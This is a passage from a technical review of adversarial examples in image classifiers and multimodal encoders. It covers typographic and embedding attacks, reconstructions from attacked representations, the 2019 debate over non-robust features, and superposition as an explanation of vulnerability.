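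The decoder may not show the word well. Ramesh and colleagues found that unCLIP is bad at drawing coherent text, and they suggest that CLIP's embedding may not record spelling precisely. That is compatible with the *Dyslexify* result, because telling 100 known words apart doesn't require exact spelling.

The apples may also come partly from outside the embedding. To make variations of a photograph, unCLIP starts from a noise pattern, x_T, which it computes by running the diffusion process backwards on the photograph. This pattern carries information that the embedding leaves out. A setting called η controls how much new randomness the decoder adds. When η is 0, the decoder reproduces the photograph, including the apple, regardless of how CLIP classified it. As η increases, the result depends less on x_T.

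A photograph's own v has the same role in Rombach and colleagues' method. Starting from fresh noise, as RCDM does, would show whether the embedding alone can produce an image of an apple.

This is a useful test case because we already know what the attack used. CLIP gives "Granny Smith" a probability of 100% without the written label and 0.02% with the "iPod" label, and this comparison comes close to an intervention test. The decoded pictures of apples suggest that the object survived in the encoding, but they leave out the word that the attack exploited. Someone who saw only these pictures would have no reason to suspect that a word had caused the error.

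Researchers have learned more about the cause by studying CLIP's internal computation. According to *Not What You Asked For*, they traced the effect to particular attention heads in the later layers. These heads pass information about the text to the part of the network that forms the final embedding. The paper also cites a test of 99 vision-language models in which typographic attacks lowered accuracy by 26% on average.

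### An attack that moves the whole embedding

An attacker can also target the embedding directly. *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* (2023) did this with ImageBind, which represents images, text, sound and other kinds of data in one space. For a photograph x and an unrelated target text t, the attack uses PGD to find the perturbation δ that minimises

1 − cos( f(x + δ), g(t) )

where f is the image encoder and g is the text encoder. The researchers attacked 100 ImageNet photographs with randomly chosen targets. A decoder called BindDiffusion, which uses an unCLIP model, then drew a picture from each embedding, and a separate classifier labelled the results. The table gives the share of images that received each label with ε at 16/255.

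| Image given to the separate classifier | Source class | Target class |
|---|---|---|
| Clean photograph | 85% | 0% |
| Attacked photograph | 77% | 0% |
| Decoded from the clean embedding | 42% | 0% |
| Decoded from the attacked embedding | 0% | 64% |

The separate classifier still classified the attacked photographs as the source class, but it classified none of the decoded pictures that way. Unlike the classifier that scored InterpretGAN's pictures, this one was not the model under attack, so a pattern that affects only ImageBind is unlikely to explain the 64%.

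The attack's objective largely explains this result. At this ε, the attacked photographs had an average similarity of 0.96 to the target text, over three times that of an ordinary photograph to its correct label. The attacked embeddings were therefore nearly the same as the text embedding of the target's name. Ramesh and colleagues had already found that an unCLIP decoder can produce reasonable pictures from a text embedding instead of an image embedding. This probably also explains why the attacked embeddings produced recognisable pictures more often than the clean ones, 64% against 42%.

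The results for the apple and these photographs therefore don't contradict each other. Whether the source object survives depends partly on how far the attacker moves the representation, as Ganeshan and colleagues found when they compared PGD with an attack on the features. The attack on ImageBind moved the embedding almost all the way to the target, which was farther than necessary to change the label. With ε at only 1/255, the average similarity to the target text was 0.57, and the attack still produced the target label 93% of the time. Decoding those embeddings would show whether the source object reappears when the attack is weaker.

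These figures also cast some doubt on whether encoders trained without class labels resist small perturbations. ImageBind learned by matching different kinds of data, and a change of one brightness level per pixel was usually enough to fool it. However, ImageBind differs from SimCLR and SwAV in many ways, and the attack on it was much stronger, with 7,500 steps of PGD instead of the single step of FGSM used on the dogs.

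Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues (2025) got a similar result in *Breaking the Illusion*, using attacked images from the same benchmark. Of the decoded pictures, 62% were labelled as the target and none as the source. The similarity between the clean and attacked embeddings was only 0.11. They then passed each attacked photograph through a variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses an image and redraws it, before giving it to ImageBind. The similarity to the clean embedding rose to 0.82.

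They made ten slightly different redrawings of each photograph and took the most common label among the ten. That was the source label for 43% of the attacked photographs and 46% of the clean ones, and it was almost never the target label.

Passing the attacked image through the VAE and running the encoder again comes close to an intervention test. It shows that the attack depends on detail that the VAE removes, but it doesn't identify that detail, because the VAE also removes a lot of other detail. The attacked images came from an existing set, so no attacker had tried to find a perturbation that would survive the VAE.

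### Newer decoders for image encoders

Several tools from 2025 and 2026 could show attacked representations in more detail, but their published tests mostly use ordinary images. Neither *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* nor *FeatInv*, the diffusion decoder of Neukirch and colleagues, reports results for attacked inputs.

A comparison by Neukirch and colleagues is relevant to the lion. *FeatInv* normally decodes a feature map, which keeps separate numbers for different parts of the picture. They also trained a version on pooled features, which average the map into a single vector, as RCDM's input does. With pooling, the share of decoded pictures that kept the original's label fell by about two-thirds for ResNet50, to 22%, and by slightly more for SwinV2, to 23%. They consider the pooled version unreliable for studying the structure of a model's features.

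RCDM might do better because it trains the whole diffusion model on the representation, whereas *FeatInv* adds a trainable part to a fixed diffusion model. Still, decoding an attacked dog image from the feature map just before pooling would provide better evidence than the lion decoded from the pooled vector. If decoding the map produced a dog and decoding the pooled vector produced a lion, the averaging step would be worth examining more closely.

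*Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* also reconstructs images from a map. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the map has 150,528 numbers, as many as the picture, so it can keep far more of the source than a single embedding. The researchers compared SigLIP, a relative of CLIP, with SigLIP2, which has the same architecture but is also trained on tasks such as captioning and filling in hidden parts of an image. SigLIP2's features gave more faithful reconstructions. The same perturbation might therefore leave more of the source visible in reconstructions from one encoder than in those from another, even if it changed the label for both.

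Two limitations of this decoder would matter for attacks. It learned from 115,000 ordinary photographs, and the paper warns that altered features may fall outside what this training covered, where the output can be implausible. It also scales the vector at each position to the same length before decoding, so it can't show a change in length alone.

Other inversion methods have trouble with these encoders even without an attack. *Readout Representation* tried to reconstruct photographs from CLIP's features by a search that uses an untrained network as the image prior, and often got a uniform block of colour. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* extended its method to a vision transformer, the architecture of many current encoders. On 185 pet photographs, the correlation between the reconstruction and the original was only 0.217,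 though it was 0.009 for an untrained version of the method.

A reconstruction may also fail because the encoder was designed to prevent it. *TrustCLIP* (2026) treats diffusion decoding as a privacy threat, because someone who obtains a photograph's CLIP features could recover much of the photograph. It trains features to resist this while keeping them useful for other tasks. With such an encoder, we would expect a poor reconstruction from an attacked image whatever the attacker had done.

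## Training on attacked images to test for features nobody can see

Reconstructions are of little use when a classifier responds to patterns that mean nothing to people. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tested for such patterns by training new classifiers on attacked images and measuring how well these classifiers labelled ordinary photographs. If a network can use the attacker's changes to learn to recognise dogs in ordinary photographs, the changes must contain features of dogs, even if nobody can see them.

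### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above 0, if it agrees with the label on average:

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

It is γ-robustly useful if it still agrees after the worst perturbation δ that the attacker's limit allows:

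E[ min_δ y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition with ρ clearly above 0 but fails the second for every γ of 0 or more, so an attacker can make it point to the wrong class on average.

The worked example with one visible patch and 100 faint pixels contains both kinds of feature. The patch has a usefulness of 1, and an attacker who may change each value by up to 0.06 can only reduce that to 0.94. The sum of the faint pixels, scaled to variance 1, has a usefulness of 0.89, but the same attacker can reduce that to −1.79.

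Ordinary training rewards a classifier for using any feature that predicts the label, so it doesn't push the classifier to prefer the patch. Ilyas and colleagues argue that small perturbations work by reversing features that the classifier learned because they do predict the label.

### Images rebuilt from a network's features

To test this, they made training sets that keep, as far as possible, only the features a chosen network uses. For each CIFAR-10 photograph x, they took another training photograph at random and adjusted it to minimise

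‖ g(x_r) − g(x) ‖₂

where g gives the numbers in the layer just before the output. The adjusted image x_r went into the new set with the label of x. This is inversion by search with no image prior. Anything left over from the starting photograph has no connection with the label on average, because the researchers chose that photograph at random.

As with the inversions described earlier, images rebuilt from a robust network looked like x, while those from a standard network tended to look like the starting photograph, so the standard network's images seem mislabeled. For example, if the search started from a ship and x showed a dog, the new set gained an image that looks like a ship but is labeled "dog".

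Ilyas and colleagues then trained new classifiers on these sets in the ordinary way and tested them on the original test photographs. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy in percent, without an attack and under attacks with two limits on the Euclidean length of the perturbation. A perturbation of length 0.5, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each colour value by about 2 on a scale from 0 to 255.

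| Training | No attack | Limit 0.25 | Limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs, ordinary training | 95.25 | 4.49 | 0.0 |
| Original photographs, adversarial training | 90.83 | 82.48 | 70.90 |
| Rebuilt from a robust network | 85.40 | 48.20 | 21.85 |
| Rebuilt from a standard network | 87.68 | 0.82 | 0.0 |
| Rebuilt from a standard network, starting from noise | 45.60 | 1.50 | 0.0 |

Standard training on images rebuilt from a robust network made a classifier somewhat robust, though much less than adversarial training does. Only the training images had changed, so the data must be part of the reason standard classifiers are easy to attack. Part of the gap between the two methods comes from the difference between rebuilt images and real photographs. On rebuilt versions of the test photographs, the same kind of classifier reached 62.49% accuracy at the smaller attack limit.

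The images rebuilt from a standard network matter more for the question of reconstruction. Those rebuilt from dogs often looked like ships, yet a new classifier trained on the rebuilt images learned to recognise dogs in ordinary photographs, with an overall accuracy of 87.68%. These near-copies therefore contain a great deal of information about the target's class. The results were the same when the new classifier had a different architecture from the old one, so the images do not simply encode the old network's weights.

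### The relabelled data set

In the paper's best-known experiment, the researchers attacked each training photograph x with PGD, using a standard classifier with loss L and a target class t:

x_adv = argmin L(x′, t), with ‖x′ − x‖₂ ≤ 0.5

They then relabelled the attacked image as t. In one version of the set, they chose t at random for each image. In the other, t was always the next class in CIFAR-10's list, so pictures that looked to a person like ordinary cats were all labelled "deer".

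In the worked example, the attacked image of class +1 gets the label −1, so throughout the relabelled set the faint pixels match the new labels and the patch matches the original ones. A classifier that learned only from the faint pixels would label about 98% of clean images correctly, while one that learned only from the patch would get every clean image wrong.

The table gives the new classifiers' accuracy on clean test photographs with their true labels, for CIFAR-10 and for a set of ImageNet photographs in nine broad classes. The limit was 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for ImageNet.

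| Training set | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked towards a random class and relabelled | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked towards the next class and relabelled | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The 43.7% score is more striking because the visible features in that training set all support a wrong answer. A classifier that had learned from those features would call a clean cat a deer. Ilyas and colleagues found that the new classifier gave such shifted labels for only 16.2% of the test photographs. They also tested the two classifiers on a newer set of photographs collected for CIFAR-10, where they scored 55% and 44%.

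A useful control used a robust classifier instead of a standard one to make the perturbations. After training on images attacked towards the next class, the new classifier gave the true label for only 5.8% of clean photographs and the next class's label for 65.5%. It had learned to associate the visible features with the wrong labels. The unusual labelling alone therefore does not produce the result, which depends on perturbations that exploit a standard classifier.

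The same idea could explain why an attack built for one network often fools another, since both may have learned the same non-robust features. To test this, the researchers trained five architectures on images altered to make a ResNet-50 predict the next class. The architectures that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by attacks built on the ResNet-50.

### What a reconstruction misses

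None of the reconstruction methods covered so far would make visible the actual patterns that carry this class information. A decoder trained on natural images might reconstruct the attacked cat as a deer, with antlers that the attacked image does not contain. A search tends to either smooth away the fine patterns or reproduce them too faintly to see.

Ilyas and colleagues similarly argue that adding a prior to make explanations easier to read hides features that are predictive for the model. They name Mahendran and Vedaldi's inversion method as one that adds such a prior. As long as a model relies on non-robust features, they write, no explanation of it can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model.

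Their experiment comes closer to an intervention test than most reconstructions do. They changed which features went with which label during training, predicted how the new classifier would behave on clean photographs, and were largely right. The result shows that the perturbations in the set contain information about deer, but it does not identify the features, because the pattern for "deer" and its location are still unknown.

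The experiment's result also applies to thousands of attacked images as a group. Nobody can train a useful classifier on the attacked panda alone, so the experiment can't show whether that one perturbation used a feature of gibbons or a quirk of GoogLeNet.

### Bugs, features and the replies of 2019

In August 2019, the online journal Distill published *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, a set of comments on the paper with an overview by Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019). A "bug" here is a fault in one classifier that has no basis in the data.

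Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that an attacker can find bugs on purpose. He trained a target classifier f and ten others, f₁ to f₁₀, with the same architecture but different random starting weights. His attack then minimises

L(f, x′, t) + averageᵢ L(fᵢ, x′, y)

The first term pushes f toward the wrong class t, while the second keeps the other ten classifiers predicting the true class y. If a perturbation added real features of the target class, the other classifiers would probably respond to them too, so this attack has to rely on something peculiar to f.

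Nakkiran measured how often each attack fooled f and how often it also made a newly trained classifier predict the target class. He then built a relabelled set from each attack, again using the next class as the target, and trained a classifier on it. The table shows his results on CIFAR-10 in percent, with each pixel changed by at most 8/255.

| Attack | Fools f | Fools a new classifier | True label after training on the set | Shifted label after training on the set |
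|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PGD | 99.6 | 52.1 | 23.7 | 40.4 |
| Nakkiran's attack | 98.6 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 75.9 |

His perturbations fool f almost every time, but a new classifier trained on the perturbed images learns nothing useful about clean photographs. It learns only to associate the visible features with the wrong labels.

Both attacks make f give the target label, so a decoder that works from one of f's late layers would probably draw something like the target class for both. The pictures would look equally convincing, so they wouldn't show whether the attacker had used a feature of deer or an accident of f's training.

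Nakkiran also made a data set that he argues has no non-robust features. The images are all black or all white with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier can tell black from white even after changes of 0.9 per pixel, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. But when he trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 of these images until it had memorised the wrong labels, changes of 0.01 flipped its classification of almost every test image. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the classifier was robust.

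Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accept both results. They say they meant to claim only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so removing bugs will not remove the problem. They add that Nakkiran's perturbations do not transfer to other classifiers, and that other classifiers learn nothing from them, which fits their account of transfer. That seems right, and it means the answer depends on the attack. Standard PGD picks up a good deal of information that generalises, but a different search can avoid it.

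In their reply, they point out that their classifier learned the hidden association more strongly than the visible one, by 43.7% to 16.2%, but this result depends on the settings. In Nakkiran's version of the experiment with standard PGD and a limit per pixel, the visible association was stronger, with 23.7% for the hidden one and 40.4% for the visible one. With a Euclidean limit of 2.5, five times that of the original paper, the hidden association was again stronger, by 33.2% to 27.3%. The hidden features helped in all three cases.

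### Leaks, copies and a loose definition

Another worry is that the relabelled images contain faint traces of visible features. Suppose a feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attacker can move it by 0.1. If the target labels are random, the feature is unrelated to them before the attack. The attack then shifts the feature slightly towards the target label in every image, and a classifier could learn from those shifts.

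Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured the leak by training a linear classifier on ten provably robust features. Trained on the random-target set, it reached 23.5% accuracy on clean photographs, which he calls a weak lower bound on the leak. He compares this with a total of 88%, but the original paper's figure for CIFAR-10 is 63.3%, so the leak may account for a larger share of the result than his comparison suggests. Trained on the set attacked towards the next class, the classifier reached only 6.81%, which is below chance. Goh concludes that non-robust features plausibly account for most of that set's 43.7%, so it is the better set to rely on.

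Eric Wallace suggested in another comment that the new classifier might just be copying the old one through its labels, which is called distillation. Engstrom and colleagues reply that it can't be copying weights, because the experiment also works across architectures. They add that copying features is what they had claimed happens, and that copied features would help on clean photographs only if they were useful there. The reply is convincing on this point. The class information does reach the perturbations through the old classifier, which learned it from correctly labelled photographs, but the old classifier is also the one under attack.

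The formal definition of a non-robust feature is easier to fault. Nakkiran calls it vacuous because, for any robust feature, one can construct a non-robust feature that has the same values on all the data. Goh (2019) makes a related point in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*. A feature that mixes a robust, useful part with a fragile part that predicts nothing still counts as useful and non-robust.

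The definition allows Goh's mixture, but the experiment rules it out as an explanation. If the attack had exploited such a mixture, pushing an image towards the next class would have flipped only the useless part and left the robust part attached to the wrong label. The new classifier would then have failed on clean photographs, but it classified 43.7% of them correctly. The evidence for hidden features therefore comes more from this result than from the formal definition.

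### An attempt to separate and draw both kinds

Kim, Lee and Ro (2022), in *Distilling Robust and Non-Robust Features in Adversarial Examples by Information Bottleneck*, tried to make non-robust features visible. They split the channels of a network's last convolutional layer into two groups, robust and non-robust, and drew what each group responds to. An information bottleneck limits how much a representation can carry about the image while keeping what predicts the label. Kim and colleagues create one by adding random noise n to the representation z and learning, for each image, how much noise σ each channel should get. They minimise

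−log p( y | z + σ·n ) + β · D_KL

The first term rewards the network for still giving the true label y. The second measures the distance between two distributions and pulls the noise in each channel towards that channel's natural variation. β sets the balance between the two terms. A channel counts as robust if its learned noise exceeds the largest natural variation of any channel, and as non-robust otherwise.

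They then passed one group of channels at a time to the rest of the network. For a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the network correctly classified 99.38% of PGD-attacked images using only the robust channels, 20.64% using only the non-robust channels, and 44.71% using all the channels together.

These accuracies look too high. On clean images, the robust channels scored 99.87%, while the full network scored 79.73%. With a larger network on Tiny-ImageNet, a set with 200 classes, the scores were 96.35% and 43.13%. Removing channels can't add information about the image, so the extra accuracy probably comes from the choice of channels, which the method fits to each image using its true label. Fitting the channels to a randomly chosen label would be a good control. If the "robust" channels then predicted that label, the split would reveal little about the attack.

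The same doubt affects their main evidence about attacks. When they fitted the split to attacked images, the non-robust channels alone gave the attack's wrong label for 93.43% of successful PGD attacks on the VGG-16. But if the method puts the channels that favour the true label into the robust group, the remaining channels will tend to favour the wrong label, whatever the attack did. The split also depends on β, and in some networks the non-robust group became the more accurate one when β was above 5.

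Kim and colleagues visualised the channels by searching for images that activate each group as strongly as possible. For attacked images, the visualisations of the non-robust channels resembled the wrong class. Kim and colleagues conclude that people can recognise non-robust features, contrary to what Ilyas and colleagues had found.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Kim and colleagues mainly used adversarially trained networks, whose features tend to be more visible, and their drawing method penalises fine patterns. A channel that responds to a recognisable object may also respond to a faint texture. The drawing would then show the object even if the attacker used the texture.

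They tested the split with an attack that increases the network's sensitivity to the non-robust channels. It lowered the VGG-16's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 27.4%, while PGD lowered it to 44.7%. Doing the same with the robust channels lowered it to 35.9%. Much of the improvement over PGD therefore does not depend on choosing the non-robust channels.

### Do the hidden features count as real?

Ilyas and colleagues tested usefulness only with classifiers trained on labels. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether other ways of learning from images could use the same features. They tried contrastive learning, which matches altered copies of one picture, masked image modelling, which fills in hidden parts, and diffusion models. For each method, they trained an encoder on the rebuilt images described above, added a linear classifier, and tested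 it on ordinary photographs. They divided its accuracy by what the same method achieves when trained on ordinary photographs, and took the lowest ratio across the methods, including supervised learning:

min_T ( accuracy with the feature / accuracy with ordinary images )

where T is the learning method. On CIFAR-10, images rebuilt from a robust network scored 0.791 and those rebuilt from a standard network scored 0.307. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one way of learning, much like a hidden trigger that someone has planted in the training data.

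The low score could also come from training the encoder without labels. The images rebuilt from a standard network still look like their random starting photographs. Such training does not push an encoder to represent a faint "dog" pattern in a picture that plainly shows a ship. The encoder may learn features of ships instead and give the linear classifier little useful information, even if the pattern itself is informative.

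Li and colleagues addressed part of this doubt with a further experiment, in which they started from random noise and made images that carry the non-robust features of a contrastive encoder. Contrastive learning reached 60.02% on these images, but supervised learning reached only 18.71%, even though it had the labels and the images contained no photograph that could interfere with training. This is better evidence that different ways of learning rely on different non-robust features.

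Li and colleagues also found that attacks transfer well between architectures trained with labels but poorly between learning methods. Some of that gap comes from how they built the attacks. One classifier's accuracy fell from 78.51% on clean images to 70.31% under an attack aimed at the full contrastive objective, 33.20% under a simpler attack that only pushed the representation away from its clean value, and 0.78% under an attack aimed at the label. The researchers accept that the distinction between learning methods is not absolute.

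They also doubted the robust features. They used AutoAttack, a combination of several attacks that is harder to withstand than PGD alone, against classifiers trained on images rebuilt from a robust network. At a limit of 0.5, about 19% of the predictions survived, close to the 21.85% that Ilyas and colleagues had reported. With a limit of 4/255 per pixel and contrastive learning instead of labels, only 0.23% survived. Little robustness therefore passes from a robust network through its images, and it hardly carries over to other ways of learning.

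Whether non-robust features are real depends partly on what "real" means. Unlike a trigger, which someone has to plant, these features come from natural photographs and help to classify new ones. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) stresses this in calling for a theory of artifacts in deep learning. It suggests that people may miss the features because human sight is not fine enough, or because the features are spread over the whole image. They can explain an attack on a supervised classifier as long as that classifier relies on them, whether or not they count as real.

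Theory shows how such features can arise without any fault in training. Ilyas and colleagues analyse two classes whose images follow bell-shaped distributions with means +μ and −μ and the same covariance Σ. The best classifier for ordinary data measures a change δ relative to the natural variation in its direction:

√( δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ )

The attacker's limit is on the ordinary length of δ. A change of 0.3 is three standard deviations in a direction where images vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, but only a tenth of one where the standard deviation is 3. This mismatch helps the attacker, and for a fixed total variation the classifier is least vulnerable when images vary equally in all directions. Adversarial training makes the learned covariance more even, so the classifier responds less to directions in which a small change used to equal many standard deviations.

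Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, extend this kind of analysis to a two-layer convolutional network. They prove that adversarial training strengthens the learning of robust features and suppresses the learning of non-robust ones, though the proof assumes data with a structure that they specified. They also report supporting experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

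The dispute was still open in 2025, when *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* proposed a third explanation, interference between features that share a layer's limited dimensions.

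## Sparse features and superposition as an account of attacks

Ilyas and colleagues argue that attacks work because classifiers rely on fragile features. On the superposition account, the features can be sturdy, and the weakness lies in how the network stores them. A layer that represents more features than it has dimensions must overlap them, so changing some features in an image also changes how strongly the network registers others. If attacks exploit this overlap, a network can register a feature that the attacker never added, and an image reconstructed from its representation will probably show that feature.

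### Three features in two dimensions

Researchers who study the internals of networks often assume that a layer represents each feature as a direction. The representation h is then a sum of directions vᵢ, each multiplied by aᵢ, the amount of that feature in the image. To read off feature j, a later layer projects h onto vⱼ. For directions of length 1, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the reading as

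vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ)

The first term is the true amount of feature j, and the sum is interference from the other features. Interference disappears when all the directions are at right angles, but a layer with 512 dimensions has room for only 512 such directions. Overlap usually causes little interference because most features are absent from any one photograph, which leaves few terms in the sum that matter. But an attacker can choose a combination of features that ordinary photographs never contain.

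In a simple symmetrical case, three features share two dimensions, with 120 degrees between their directions. Any two directions have a dot product of −½, so the reading of feature 3 is a₃ − ½(a₁ + a₂). Suppose a later layer responds to feature 3 only when this reading exceeds 0.2.

| Image | Amounts of features 1, 2 and 3 | Representation | Reading of feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.1 v₃ | 0.1 |
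| Features 1 and 2 lowered by 0.2 | 0, 0, 0.3 | 0.3 v₃ | 0.3 |
| Feature 3 raised by 0.2 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.3 v₃ | 0.3 |

Lowering features 1 and 2 makes the later layer respond to feature 3, although the attacker didn't raise feature 3. Raising feature 3 directly produces exactly the same representation. As with the patch and the faint pixels, we can't distinguish the two attacks with a decoder. We can distinguish them by intervening on the image, because restoring features 1 and 2 to their clean amounts undoes the first attack but has no effect on the second.

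What an attacker can do depends on how the features are arranged, as well as on how crowded they are. In this symmetrical arrangement, the three readings always have the same order as the true amounts, so a network that picked the largest reading would never make a mistake. Stevinson and colleagues compare two other arrangements of three directions in a plane, both with features 1 and 2 at right angles. In one, feature 3 lies halfway between them, so changing it doesn't affect the choice between 1 and 2. In the other, it lies at 45 degrees to feature 1 and 135 degrees to feature 2, so adding 0.1 of feature 3 shifts the balance towards feature 1 by about 0.14.

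### Controlling superposition in a toy model

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a trained image classifier, so researchers can't measure their overlap directly. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis of Goodfire avoided this problem by using a toy model that Elhage and colleagues had introduced in 2022. The model compresses 100 input features into 20 numbers and is trained to recover all 100 from them. When each feature is rarely present in the training data, the model learns to pack more features into the 20 numbers, so researchers can control superposition by changing how often features appear.

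Gorton and Lewis trained 30 of these models on data in which each feature was present between 10% and 100% of the time. They measured how much a perturbation 10% as long as the average input could increase the recovery error. With attacks calculated from the model's weights, the correlation between vulnerability and the number of features per dimension was about 0.99. An ordinary gradient attack gave the same overall trend, but with a clear dip in vulnerability where the models arranged features in opposite pairs.

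Changing how often features occur also changes the inputs under attack, so the correlation could partly reflect the data. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should have made the models with more features per dimension look safer, because inputs with fewer active features leave an attacker fewer paths through the model. Their reverse experiment is more convincing because it compares models at the same feature frequency. They retrained the models on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs, and the resulting robust models had fewer features per dimension and were less vulnerable. Of the two models they examined in detail, the non-robust one had about twice as much interference between features on average.

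Robust models were often even harder to attack than expected from their number of features per dimension. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of features are more vulnerable than others, as the example of three directions in a plane suggests.

This toy model has no labels, so an attack on it can only make the recovery worse. The model cannot be used to test whether interference also causes wrong classifications.

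### Predicting attacks from the overlaps

Stevinson and colleagues built a toy classifier for which the correct answer is always known. Each input contains several pieces of evidence for each class, and the correct label is the class with the largest total. They can therefore recompute the correct label after an attack and count the attack as successful only if that label has stayed the same. The network compresses the input through a matrix W and then scores each class c by projecting the result onto a class direction w_c. For an attack from source class s to target class t, the best perturbation of a given length is

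δ ∝ Wᵀ(w_t − w_s)

PGD found nearly this direction, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97, compared with 0 for random directions. This is weak evidence about the role of overlap, because in a linear network the formula is close to the gradient that PGD follows, so the two should agree whether or not the features overlap. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, still reached a similarity of 0.55 in a network with 90 classes and 30 dimensions.

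If the class directions are at right angles, the attack given by the formula changes only the evidence for the source and target classes. When the directions overlap, interference causes the attack to change the evidence for other classes too, which may be why perturbations look like noise. When Stevinson and colleagues kept one class at right angles to the rest, attacks between the other classes did not change the evidence for that class.

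They also varied the number of classes per dimension. When every class had its own dimension, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. A network with ten classes in five dimensions correctly classified 87.2% of attacked inputs, while one with eight classes in two dimensions correctly classified only 11.1%. The second network had fewer classes, so the drop isn't due to there being more wrong answers to reach.

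Overlap could also explain why some attacks transfer between networks. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks from different random starts on data in which inputs occurred independently, in pairs, or in a pattern that linked all the classes. As the pattern grew stronger, the networks' feature arrangements became more alike, and the share of attacks that transferred rose from 5% to 33% to 98%.

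If image classifiers behave in the same way, superposition could account for the results on both sides of the 2019 dispute. Attacks that exploit overlaps shared by many networks would transfer between them and would carry information that a new classifier could learn, as in the relabelled data set. Nakkiran's attack, which fooled one classifier and almost no others, would rely on overlaps found only in that classifier. Gorton and Lewis explain the relabelled data similarly, but neither paper repeats those experiments to test the idea.

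### Vision transformers with a narrow layer

To test the account on images, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the class scores. A narrower layer forces the class directions to overlap more. In one example, an attack that changed the label of a truck to "car" also pushed the network away from "horse" and towards "ship", as the overlaps between class directions predicted.

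They measured how well this prediction worked across many attacks, leaving out the source and target classes because any successful attack must affect them. The table combines several of their results for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. Overlap is the average absolute cosine similarity between class directions, and the attack is PGD with ε = 2/255.

| Dimensions in the narrow layer | Overlap | Correlation between predicted and actual pattern | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
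|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The correlations fall as the layer widens, as Stevinson and colleagues had predicted, and they found the same trend on three other data sets and in two other architectures. However, part of the high correlation at two dimensions comes from the set-up. Any successful attack must move the representation from "truck" towards "car", and there are few ways to do that in two dimensions, so that move largely determines the effects on the other eight classes.

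The last column is harder to reconcile with the toy classifier, where giving each class its own dimension removed every adversarial example. In the transformer, widening the layer from two dimensions to ten cut the overlap by about four-fifths, but the attack still reduced the number of correctly classified images by about 85%, compared with about 80% at two dimensions.

Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to argue that vulnerability isn't just a lack of capacity. Accuracy on blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted images fell along with clean accuracy as the layer narrowed, while accuracy under attack hardly changed. That is a fair argument, but the figures also suggest that overlap between the class directions is not the main reason these transformers are vulnerable. Features in earlier layers may still overlap, and most of the attack's effect may arise there. The paper itself concludes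 that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but has not been shown to be necessary, and that it may matter less in networks with plenty of capacity.

A network can also become crowded without a narrow layer. Weight decay, a standard training method that penalises large weights, tends to make a network use fewer dimensions than it has. As Stevinson and colleagues increased weight decay, the number of dimensions in effective use fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between the predicted and actual patterns rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

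Their explanation of transfer may not cover every image classifier. Transformers trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 arranged their classes similarly in each run, with "cat" near "dog". A transformer pretrained on 14 million other images reached nearly 100% accuracy after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, but its classes were evenly spaced and in a different order in each run.

### Splitting a perturbation into components

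Researchers can also study an attack's effect by splitting the change it makes to a representation into parts. In *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024) did this for five convolutional classifiers, using about 42,000 attacked photographs of vehicles, animals and fruit. They subtracted the clean representation at a late layer from the attacked one and looked for a few directions that accounted for most of the difference.

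The change was concentrated, but not in a tiny number of directions. In a ResNet50 layer with 2,048 channels, 2.7% of the directions, or about 55, accounted for half of the variation that PGD caused, and about 24% accounted for nine-tenths. In a ResNet18 layer with 512 channels, the corresponding shares were 11.5% and 58.3%.

In a second analysis, Mikriukov and colleagues reduced each group of attacks to three components. They then moved the clean representation along one component at a time, by no more than the attack had moved it in that direction. In every case, at least one component raised the probability of the target class and lowered that of the source class, though more slowly than the full perturbation did. Another component usually supported the source class.

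This intervention inside the network supports the claim that some components account for most of the attack's effect, but it doesn't show what those components represent. When the researchers looked for recognisable concepts in attacked photographs of fire trucks, they found some familiar ones, such as the windscreen, and a new one that they could not interpret.

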